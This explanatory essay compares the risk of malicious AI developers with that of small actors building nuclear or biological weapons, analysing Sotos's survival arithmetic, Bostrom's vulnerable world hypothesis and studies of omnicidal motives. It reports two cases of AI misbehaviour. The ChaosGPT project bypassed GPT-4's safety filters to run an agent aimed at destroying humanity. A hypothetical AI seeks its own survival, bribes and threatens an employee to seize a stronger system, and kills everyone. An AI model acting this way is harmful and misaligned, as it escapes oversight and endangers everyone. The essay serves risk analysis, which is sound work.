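# Comparing the risk of malicious AI developers with the risk of small actors building weapons of mass destruction

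## The two threats and the dispute over which comes first

People who study global catastrophes disagree about which of two dangers deserves attention first. One is malicious developers, meaning people or groups who would build, alter or seize an extremely powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to cause grave harm or take power by force. The other is individuals and small groups obtaining nuclear or biological weapons, perhaps with help from AI systems much like those already on sale. The order matters because governments and foundations have limited money and attention for rare disasters, and because the two dangers require different precautions. Securing a data centre, for example, does not protect anyone from a pathogen.

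Some of the disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it, though, comes from writers who use the same words in different senses.

### Basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of thought. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos adopts that definition and contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a computing system that far outdoes people in only one or a few fields. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants.

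The strongest AI systems of late 2026 fall between the two. They solve open problems in mathematics and write a lot of software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind the products of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. But superintelligence is still a forecast, because no company has shown a system that beats people by a wide margin at nearly everything, including laboratory work and politics.

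A small actor is an individual or group without the resources of a state, from a lone attacker to an organisation with members, money and laboratories of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its account of malicious use with such an organisation, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 five of its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, according to the paper, and injuring thousands.

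That attack used a chemical weapon. Many legal and military definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" include chemical weapons, but here the term means only nuclear and biological weapons that can kill very many people, because those are the ones comparable to a superintelligence. Chemical attacks are still useful as history because they show what small groups have tried and how far they got.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and they include a permanent dystopia even if most people survive. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst disasters in history, but it would probably not be an existential catastrophe, because more than seven billion people would be left to rebuild.

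Sotos defines "existential threat" more loosely, to include the collapse of civilisation. By collapse he means a profound loss of technological capacity, for instance enough to make interstellar communication impossible. A society could recover from such a loss over some centuries. More weapons can plausibly cause a collapse than can cause extinction, so his definition alone gives weapons a somewhat stronger claim to priority than a stricter one would.

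### Three meanings of "malicious superintelligence"

Sotos explains in a footnote that he uses "malevolent" to mean simply "harmful", because a machine with a badly specified goal would look malevolent to its victims. That usage is reasonable from the victims' point of view, but anyone trying to prevent the harm needs to know where it comes from, and "malicious superintelligence" can refer to three different things.

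The simplest case is an AI that somebody builds to do harm. A weak version appeared in 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that an open-source project called ChaosGPT bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent, a program that acts on its own towards a goal, with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people, but it got no further because it could not make long-term plans, break into computers or spread.

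An obedient AI can be just as dangerous if it has a harmful owner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks readers to picture powerful AI as a "country of geniuses", 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel laureate. If these geniuses simply follow instructions, they are mercenaries, and a dictator or a rogue company that controlled them might come to dominate the world. Such an AI has no harmful goals of its own, so under a different owner it could run hospitals, whereas an AI built to destroy might stay dangerous after its maker had died or repented.

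Another threat is misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its makers did not intend and can do harm without any human malice. In Bostrom's famous thought experiment, a company wants paper clips and its AI converts the whole Earth into the means of making them. A misaligned AI might also kill people deliberately. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company trains an AI to produce entertaining social media posts. The AI acquires a human-like desire to survive, then bribes and frightens an employee of another firm into handing over a more powerful system. The machines eventually exterminate humanity, though no person in the story wanted that.

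One reassuring argument is that hardly anybody wants to kill everyone, and the few who do lack the money and skill to build an advanced AI. This applies most directly to people who might try to repeat ChaosGPT, but even there it is weaker than it looks, because the people behind ChaosGPT used a model that a rich company had already built. It applies much less to the dictator, who has money and wants to rule the world's population rather than kill it. It doesn't apply to the paper clip case, where the outcome would be the same even if everyone at the company were kind.

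If engineers learned to make every AI pursue exactly the aims its makers intended, they would solve the paper clip problem but give the dictator a more reliable tool. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that reducing one danger can increase the other, because some influential techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly make misuse easier. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some AI could be dangerous by design, so it would not be covered by the sceptics' objection that AI's dangers are accidental side effects of how engineers build it.

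Published classifications divide these risks differently, which adds to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them by who bears primary responsibility: people in cases of misuse, the AI system in cases of misalignment, and no single party when harm emerges from many systems interacting. Critch and Tsimerman ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. They class both the social media AI and a murderous cult as intentional killers, but in separate categories.

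Google DeepMind's scheme leaves a more serious gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm, and misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm, in both cases against the developer's intent. Neither definition covers a malicious developer whose AI does exactly as it is told. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas are not exhaustive, and their plan does include security against people who would steal a model. But it can do little about a malicious developer, because the developer would have to carry it out.

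### The rival positions

Yampolskiy considers people deliberately designing malevolent AI the most important problem in AI safety, ahead of the design errors that most of the field was working on when he wrote.

Sotos argues that weapons already in human hands, especially biological ones, should come first, and that worry about superintelligence distracts people from them. To support this, he calculates how little one more dangerous mind would add to the danger in a world where thousands of people could already end civilisation.

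On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* They accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats but argue that superintelligence is "uniquely pressing", largely because companies are racing to build it.

Amodei puts the dangers side by side in a list of five: AI autonomy, misuse by actors such as terrorists to cause destruction, misuse by an already powerful actor to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

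These positions don't quite answer the same question. Yampolskiy ranks dangers within AI, comparing malice with error. Sotos compares weapons with superintelligence of every kind, since he doesn't distinguish a malicious machine from a misaligned one. Yudkowsky and Soares do contradict Sotos, but the AI they have in mind kills everyone because its makers pushed past an unknown threshold, even if no one intended harm. So none of them compares malicious developers alone with small actors building weapons. Amodei comes closest, but he lists the dangers without ranking them.

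ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported in September that the debate had intensified after several AI executives endorsed slowing the technology's development. According to the report, many researchers worry more about people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries than about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and suggested they help AI companies recruit.

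The narrower worry about terrorists has meanwhile gained official recognition. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers and the risk teams at government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Their concern does not establish how likely such an attack is, or whether it would kill dozens of people or millions.

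### A common chain for comparing them

Both threats must pass through the same stages before they harm anyone, so they can be compared even though one involves a machine that does not yet exist.

| Link in the chain | Malicious developer | Small actor with a nuclear or biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | How many people or groups could build, alter or seize a powerful enough AI? | How many could make or acquire such a weapon? |
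| Motive | How many of them would use it for mass killing or conquest? | How many of them want mass death? |
| Access | Can they get the chips, money and staff, or steal a finished model? | Can they get the materials, equipment and practical skill? |
| Reach of harm | Could humanity stop the AI, or recover afterwards? | How far would the damage spread, and could humanity recover? |
| Timing | When might such an AI exist? | Is the weapon within reach now, and is it getting easier to obtain? |
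| Safeguards | How much would a given precaution lower the risk? | How much would a given precaution lower the risk? |

The expected number of successful attacks a year is the number of people capable of an attack, multiplied by the chance that each one tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people could carry out a certain attack, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeded, the expected number would be 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a new tool raised the number of capable people to 10,000 and changed nothing else, it would be one a decade. A single developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would be as likely to cause one as the original 1,000 people combined.

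In real cases, the links affect one another. Access largely determines how many actors are capable of an attack, and a tool that makes an attack easier may bring in people whose motives differ from those of the trained specialists who could already carry one out. So it would be wrong to estimate motive among today's experts and apply the result unchanged to everyone with a chatbot.

Priorities also depend on how people weigh the likelihood of an event against how much harm it could do, so people who agree on every number can still disagree about which threat comes first. Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths over the next ten years may prioritize a fairly likely attack that would kill a million people, while someone who thinks extinction is worse than any disaster humanity could survive may prioritize a much less likely event that could cause it.

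The two threats also overlap. The table separates them by how much of the planning and work the attackers' AI can do. A terrorist who gets help from an ordinary AI model in making a biological weapon belongs in the right-hand column, while a group that steals a superintelligence and orders it to make the same weapon belongs in the left, though the pathogen might be identical. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments ends up releasing a deadly disease. Hendrycks and colleagues blur the line further when they write that advanced AI could itself "constitute a weapon of mass destruction" in terrorists' hands.

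Timing involves more than which danger arrives first. A weapon may be available for years before anyone uses it. In a passage that Axios quotes, Amodei would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one once millions of people have had the means for a few years. A later danger can also need earlier work if defences against it take a long time to build.

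The last link, safeguards, can overturn a ranking based on all the others. If nobody knows how to reduce the larger risk, the next million dollars may do more good if spent on the smaller one. Some precautions also reduce one risk but increase the other. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that restricting powerful AI to a trusted few might reduce terrorism but give those few, or whoever displaces them, the means to entrench a tyranny.

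## How the number of capable actors drives the risk

Sotos's case for putting weapons ahead of superintelligence depends on arithmetic about how many people could end civilisation. He originally did this arithmetic in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) to try to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He suggested that they destroy themselves once biotechnology gives enough people the means to do so. In his 2021 essay, he added a superintelligence to the same model.

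### The formula

If N people or groups could each end civilisation, and each has the same probability, P, of doing so in any one year, then the chance that a particular one does not do so that year is 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so that year is (1 − P)^N, and the chance that civilisation lasts y years is (1 − P)^(N × y).

The median survival time is the number of years after which that chance has fallen to one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives N × y × ln(1 − P) = ln(0.5), and therefore:

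median survival time = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

For small P, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.69 / (N × P). The product N × P is the annual hazard, the expected number of catastrophes per year.

Sotos first assumes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. The annual hazard is then 0.003, and civilisation's median survival time is 231 years. The median falls to 23 years with 30,000 biologists and to 3.8 years with 180,000, his rough count of people with advanced genetic skills.

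In the example where the median time to collapse is 231 years, the chance of collapse passes 1% after a little over three years and 5% after 17. The 2018 paper recommends planning around these shorter periods because a defence may take a decade to develop. It also shows that if the number of capable people grows by 2% a year, the median falls from 231 years to 86.

Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist raises N from 3,000 to 3,001 and lowers the median by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 biologists, it would lower the median by less than seven hours. The loss is a hundred times smaller with ten times as many biologists because it equals the old median divided by N + 1, and the old median is itself proportional to 1/N. This is Sotos's square law, from which he concludes that the world's first superintelligence could matter no more to human survival than one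 more molecular biologist.

Sotos recognises that a superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a biologist, so he counts an actor three times as likely as the others to end civilisation as three ordinary actors. This rule works well as long as no actor's yearly probability of ending civilisation exceeds about 10%. A superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would then be equivalent to adding 100 biologists to the 3,000 already counted, which Sotos calls "hardly a newsworthy event". It would shorten civilisation's median lifespan of 231 years by about seven years.

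### What the square law measures

The algebra is right, but the square law describes median years lost, which is an odd measure of danger. Someone with a month to live loses less by taking up a dangerous sport than a twenty-year-old does, though the sport is equally dangerous to both. Similarly, a civilisation with a median of 3.8 years left has little to lose, so an extra actor shortens that median by only 11 minutes.

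The extra actor adds about P to the annual hazard, whatever N is. The exact amount is a little less than P, because one of the other actors might cause a collapse anyway. With 3,000 others, an actor with a one-in-a-million chance adds 0.997 in a million to the probability of collapse this year, and with 180,000 others it adds 0.84 in a million. The added danger this year therefore hardly changes, while the loss in median years falls by a factor of about 3,600.

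The square law also applies to every human in the model. Removing one of the 30,000 biologists would gain less than seven hours, so by that measure no single biologist is worth worrying about, yet together they would probably end civilisation within a generation. Priorities should depend on how much each source contributes to the total hazard and how much safer the world would be without it.

Sotos makes this comparison possible by citing a 2008 survey in which scholars of existential risk gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the opposing view, he raises this to 5% every year, which makes the superintelligence as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. He then argues that 50,000 capable humans are a more likely and more immediate prospect than murderous software, but he doesn't put the 5% back into his formula. Doing so gives very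 different results in the two worlds he describes.

| With a superintelligence at 5% a year | 3,000 capable people | 180,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival time, people only | 231 years | 3.8 years |
| Median survival time, people and AI | 13 years | 3.0 years |
| AI's share of the annual hazard | about 94% | about 22% |
| Gain from removing the AI | 218 years | 10 months |
| Gain from removing all the capable people | 9 months | 10.5 years |

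If 3,000 people are capable, nearly all the risk comes from the superintelligence, and stopping all the biologists would gain nine months. The two sources pose equal risk at about 51,000 people. With 180,000, Sotos's priorities are right, and disarming the humans would gain more than ten years. His conclusion therefore depends on there being a great many capable people, or on each being more likely than one in a million to act.

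Sotos's own essay contains a human version of the same result. In case ending civilisation requires money more than knowledge, he counts the 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until it ended would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15% yearly chance, the median would fall to 4.2 years, and that billionaire would account for about 98% of the hazard. Sotos uses the example to show how dangerous people are, but the formula also applies to actors that aren't human.

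The 5% is deliberately high. Spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, the survey's figure would be about 0.06% a year, equal to the risk from about 560 biologists. In the 3,000-person world, that would be 16% of the hazard, and the median would fall from 231 years to 195. But this lower figure understates the danger in a world that has a superintelligence, because it already allows for the possibility that nobody builds one this century.

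### The ceiling

Sotos also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the square law. Risk cannot exceed 100%, so if 3,000 biologists without moral constraints create a 99% chance of collapse within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point.

The size of each danger's contribution depends on which is counted first. If a superintelligence with a 5% annual chance of causing collapse is added to Sotos's estimate, the chance of collapse within 20 years rises only from 99% to 99.64%. But if governments completely eliminated the danger from biologists, the superintelligence alone would still leave a 64% chance of collapse. Its contribution looks negligible only when the danger from biologists is treated as fixed, and it grows as Sotos's programme to reduce that danger succeeds.

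The ceiling argument is more persuasive when it is about time. People who could end civilisation may already exist, but superintelligence doesn't, so civilisation will face the risk from superintelligence only if it survives until one is built. If that were ten years away, a world with 180,000 capable people would have only a 17% chance of surviving until then, compared with 97% for a world with 3,000. In the first world, it makes sense to address the risk from biologists at once and the risk from superintelligence later. In the second, civilisation will almost certainly have to face superintelligence, so preparations that take ten years need to begin now.

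### Who counts as capable

So the ranking turns on N and P, and both are weakly supported.

The 180,000 comes from PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature. Sotos searched for articles published from 2008 to 2015 under the heading "genetic techniques" and found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more articles. Some people publish under more than one name, so he treats the figure as a maximum. A larger problem is that ending civilisation would require much more than the ability to write five articles on genetics.

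His 2018 paper applies a stricter test, counting only those with the "full stack", who can make or otherwise get the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. He doesn't hold the geneticists to that standard. In 2018 he describes them as a pool of skilled people that a few new discoveries could turn into a threat, and concedes that the number engineering organisms is "certainly far smaller". In 2021 he uses the full 180,000 in the formula, assuming that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques could create such a plague or at least copy one.

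The number of people rich enough to count depends just as much on assumptions. Sotos finds 228 people and families who could pay for the project if it cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and about two dozen if it cost $50 billion. At the same one-in-a-million probability, the median time until civilisation ends would be about 3,000 years in the first case and 29,000 in the second. Depending on who counts as capable, the median in his model therefore ranges from less than four years to about 29,000.

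Capability also comes in degrees. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that potential misusers differ in money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can rarely pass on in writing. The same information could be hazardous in a rogue state's hands but harmless in a would-be bioterrorist's. The paper adds that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build nuclear weapons.

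These differences undermine the assumption that P is the same for every actor, because an actor's yearly probability includes the chance that an attempt would work. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack or accident as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. If an event happened, one of the powerful actors would be the likely culprit, but as the number of necessary steps falls, the weak actors quickly become more likely to be responsible.

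Suppose, for illustration, that a strong actor completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about a third of the time and a weak one about once in ten million attempts, so a successful attack almost certainly came from a strong actor. With two steps, the success rates are 81% and 4%, and a successful attack is about 50 times as likely to have come from a weak actor as from a strong one. This is a better reason for Sotos's worry about helpful software than his head count. A tool that removed steps could shift most of the danger from a few governments to many weak actors, even if no one's motives changed.

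Uneven probabilities also weaken his claim that the weapon with the most potential users dominates the total. The claim follows if everybody has the same P. But if each of the two nuclear leaders had a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation, together they would contribute two-thirds as much risk as 3,000 biologists who each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance.

### How likely they are to act

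Sotos chose the one-in-a-million figure as an illustration rather than deriving it from data, and thinks it is probably too low. It covers every reason someone might set off a catastrophe, including greed, mental illness and incompetence, so it is partly an accident rate. Evidence about people who actually want mass death has to come from outside the formula.

When P is this uncertain, using a single best guess can mislead. Suppose P for each of the 180,000 geneticists is equally likely to be two in a million per year or practically zero. Putting the average, one in a million, into the formula gives civilisation a 17% chance of lasting ten years. The actual chance is about 51%, because in one of the two cases there is hardly any danger. Sotos (2018) argues that variation around an average P makes the outlook worse than his model suggests. This is true when some people are more dangerous than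 others, but uncertainty about the average itself makes the outlook better.

The model also assumes that people don't influence one another, which is doubtful because real plotters recruit each other, copy earlier attacks and respond to the same wars and ideologies. If an attack takes a team of five, 3,000 specialists can form at most 600 separate teams. Defences are shared too, so one good vaccine could remove many people from the list of capable actors in a single year. Sotos allows for this by saying that N reflects the balance between offence and defence. A superintelligence would be the least independent actor, since it could help or hinder the others.

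*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) offers a rough check on the product of N and P. It starts from a record of about one bioterrorism incident a year, though many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Among past chemical and biological attacks, those with ten times as many deaths have been about a third as likely. Extrapolating that pattern to five billion deaths gives a yearly probability of about 14 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assume that one in ten such disasters would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction probability of 1.4 in a million.

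Since Sotos counts collapses of civilisation as well as extinctions, 14 in a million is the fairer comparison. His annual hazard is 3,000 in a million with 3,000 biologists and 180,000 in a million with 180,000, or about 200 to 13,000 times that figure. The 14-in-a-million estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from much smaller attacks to one that kills most of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also warn that historical data miss technology that makes advanced biological weapons far easier to build, which they consider the main source of future risk. Still, anyone who prefers Sotos's numbers needs a reason other than a count of journal authors to think that the risk has already risen by a factor of hundreds.

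### What survival so far shows

If 180,000 people had held this power since the end of 2015, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of using it, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until late 2026. With 3,000 such people, the chance would have been 97%. Civilisation's survival therefore favours the smaller number by about seven to one. This evidence is useful, though not overwhelming, and it does almost nothing to distinguish 3,000 people from 24, because survival was nearly certain in both cases.

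Some philosophers object to drawing any such conclusion because nobody can look back on the end of their own civilisation. People would find an unbroken record of survival however dangerous the world had been. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that past frequencies systematically understate the danger of any event that would leave no observers.

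Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. He imagines an Earth where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and some eruptions end all life there. Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations, finds no fatal eruption in its past and couldn't have found one. Jill lives on Mars and would have survived to record Earth's destruction. She sees that Earth has lasted and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows all the same facts about Earth's history. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same conclusion.

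Thomas accepts part of the opposing case, that planets that have survived will tend to have recorded fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But a planet is also more likely to survive if the true rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel out. His argument seems right, so the years since 2015 count as evidence against Sotos's highest figure. The smaller attacks in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data are evidence whether or not he is right, because enough people survived to record them.

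The past is a much weaker guide to weapons that nobody could have built until recently. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers the argument that an easy way of destroying the world cannot exist, because it would have happened by now. He finds this reasonable for things that might arise by chance. But random processes explore possibilities very slowly, and even billions of years have covered only a tiny fraction of the ways in which water molecules can be arranged. Someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous possibilities. If AI speeds up this directed search, a decade without a catastrophe beforehand is weak evidence that the next decade will be safe.

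### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom approaches the same problem through a thought experiment, without estimating the number of capable actors. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

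He doubts that anyone could have kept the secret. Szilard would have had to tell colleagues about the danger to persuade them not to publish, and that would have spread the idea. Closing every physics department would have made the displaced students wonder why. Governments could have seized batteries and banned glass, but glass would still have been everywhere. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

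From this Bostrom develops the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most people are largely self-interested, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. His threshold for devastation is lower than Sotos's for collapse, and covers anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting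 over a decade.

Bostrom uses "easy nukes" as an example of a vulnerability in which mass destruction becomes too easy for small groups. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one attack can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year produce a disease able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Sotos's model doesn't make this distinction because it assumes that every attack ends civilisation. Its N counts only actors capable of such an attack, so it excludes those who can destroy just one city, though hundreds of them together might be as dangerous as one actor it counts.

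Sotos and Bostrom also mean different things by one in a million. Sotos means each person's chance of acting in a given year, so the risk from each person recurs every year. Bostrom means the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual, and thinks it plausible that the true share is higher, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the share were one in a million among 180,000 geneticists, there would be about one chance in six that the group included even one such person. If it included none, it would gain one only if someone new joined or an existing member changed. The danger from a small, stable group of specialists may therefore be much lower than Sotos's formula implies, and it would rise sharply if the same ability spread to the general public.

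The difference affects how much prevention can achieve. In Sotos's formula, halving the number of willing people halves the annual hazard. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so devastating civilisation might take one willing person or many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. If that number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance of this is about 7.5%.

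Sotos's own model shows a similar pattern once the danger is high. Halving the number of biologists cuts the chance of collapse over 20 years from about 6% to 3% if there are 3,000 of them, but only from 97% to 83% if there are 180,000. Prevention aimed at individuals works best while few of them have a dangerous capability, which is an argument for controlling access to it before it spreads.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts this with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as extremes with many positions between them.

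The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. His 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to Bostrom's paper before its journal publication. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, but he had not yet seen a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that an individual working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had looked at the theoretical killing power of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. By Sandberg's estimates, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the same killing power per dollar.

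Hanson's evidence is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a large N as established, because if the number of people able to cause mass death had been climbing steeply for decades, one might expect some sign of it in the record. The evidence is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden discovery. In the "easy nukes" story, a chart of the damage done by lone attackers would have looked flat until somebody tried the glass and the battery. Killing power per dollar is also a poor guide to the danger of a contagious disease, which spreads at no further cost to the attacker.

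Hanson also worries about how people would respond. When means of mass destruction are widely available, Bostrom's general remedy is policing thorough enough to intercept almost anyone preparing an attack. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. Hanson replies with the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". He sees unlikely but extreme scenarios on both sides, including some in which stronger government is itself the catastrophe, and no easy way to weigh them.

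## Who would want to cause mass death

The chance that a capable person will act matters as much as the number of capable people, but it is harder to observe. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, but everyone is peaceful. In the second, only one such weapon exists and only a quarter of the population can use it, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer people who can use them.

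Motive matters much less for accidents. Torres also imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy civilisation and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. Someone would almost certainly press one within ten years. If each person instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance per decade of deliberately pressing it, the overall chance would be about 5%. So a technology that careless people can misuse may be very dangerous even if hardly anybody wants mass death.

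### People who have wished for it

Torres argues that most terrorists and governments would not end the world even if they could, because their aims depend on its survival. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. In a longer paper, *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) adds that anyone aiming at human extinction would have to want their own death as well as everyone else's. Some groups have wanted one or the other, but Torres found no notable group that had wanted both. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997, for example, did not try to kill the rest of humanity.

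Two years later Torres published a survey of real people who had said they wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) recounts several of the cases. James Ellison, who led a far-right American militia, believed that a race war would hasten the return of Christ. The Gaia Liberation Front declared that the Earth would be better off without people. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

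Torres's test for such people is whether they would press a doomsday button, and Torres thinks Harris plausibly would have. But pressing a button takes a second, while making a weapon might take years, so we learn little from the test about how many people with the wish would work to fulfill it. As the philosopher Simon Knutsson noted, the survey also leaves out anyone who kept such wishes to themselves, which is what a careful plotter would do. We can therefore learn from the survey that these people exist, but not how common they are.

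In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems, whether through despair, delusion or a private system of belief. They are reassured that one person would find it very hard to do this alone. A group would need a shared ideology, and few ideologies lead to the end of the world.

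Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of people who might. Some believers hold that a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can begin, though they are dangerous only if they think it is their job to start the destruction. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. "Strong negative utilitarians" hold that morality is about reducing suffering, which seems to imply that painlessly ending all life would be good. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this in 1958 as an objection to the theory, and Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted it as a goal. Since then, FJehn notes, somebody used conventional explosives to bomb a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025, out of a related belief that people should not be born.

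Many people on such lists want something short of extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted civilisation to collapse. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Even Aum Shinrikyo is a doubtful case, since the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed its members and concluded that they hoped to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards. These distinctions make deliberate extinction look less likely, but a disaster that kills a billion people could serve any of the four aims.

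Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or a global collapse in the near to medium term, though it is theoretically possible. They consider sabotage an easier route. Wrecking a mission to deflect an asteroid, for example, might take only modest skill, but it would end the world only if an asteroid were already on its way. Their conclusion depends more on terrorists' lack of ability than of motive, so it holds only while the technical barriers remain. They name AI as one of the technologies that might lower those barriers considerably.

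### Skill and the wish to kill

Amodei thinks that AI could increase the number of people able to cause mass death and also give that ability to people who want to use it. He builds on a 2000 essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Large-scale killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that the two rarely go together. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would give the same ability to the loner, who lacks the biologist's reasons for restraint.

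Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 experts could carry out an attack and that one expert in 100,000 would want to. Another ten million people lack the skill, and one in 10,000 of them would want to. The expected number of people both willing and able is then 0.01. If AI gave all ten million the experts' skill, the number of capable people would rise about 10,000-fold, but the expected number both willing and able would rise about 100,000-fold, to roughly 1,000. Both N and P in Sotos's formula would increase.

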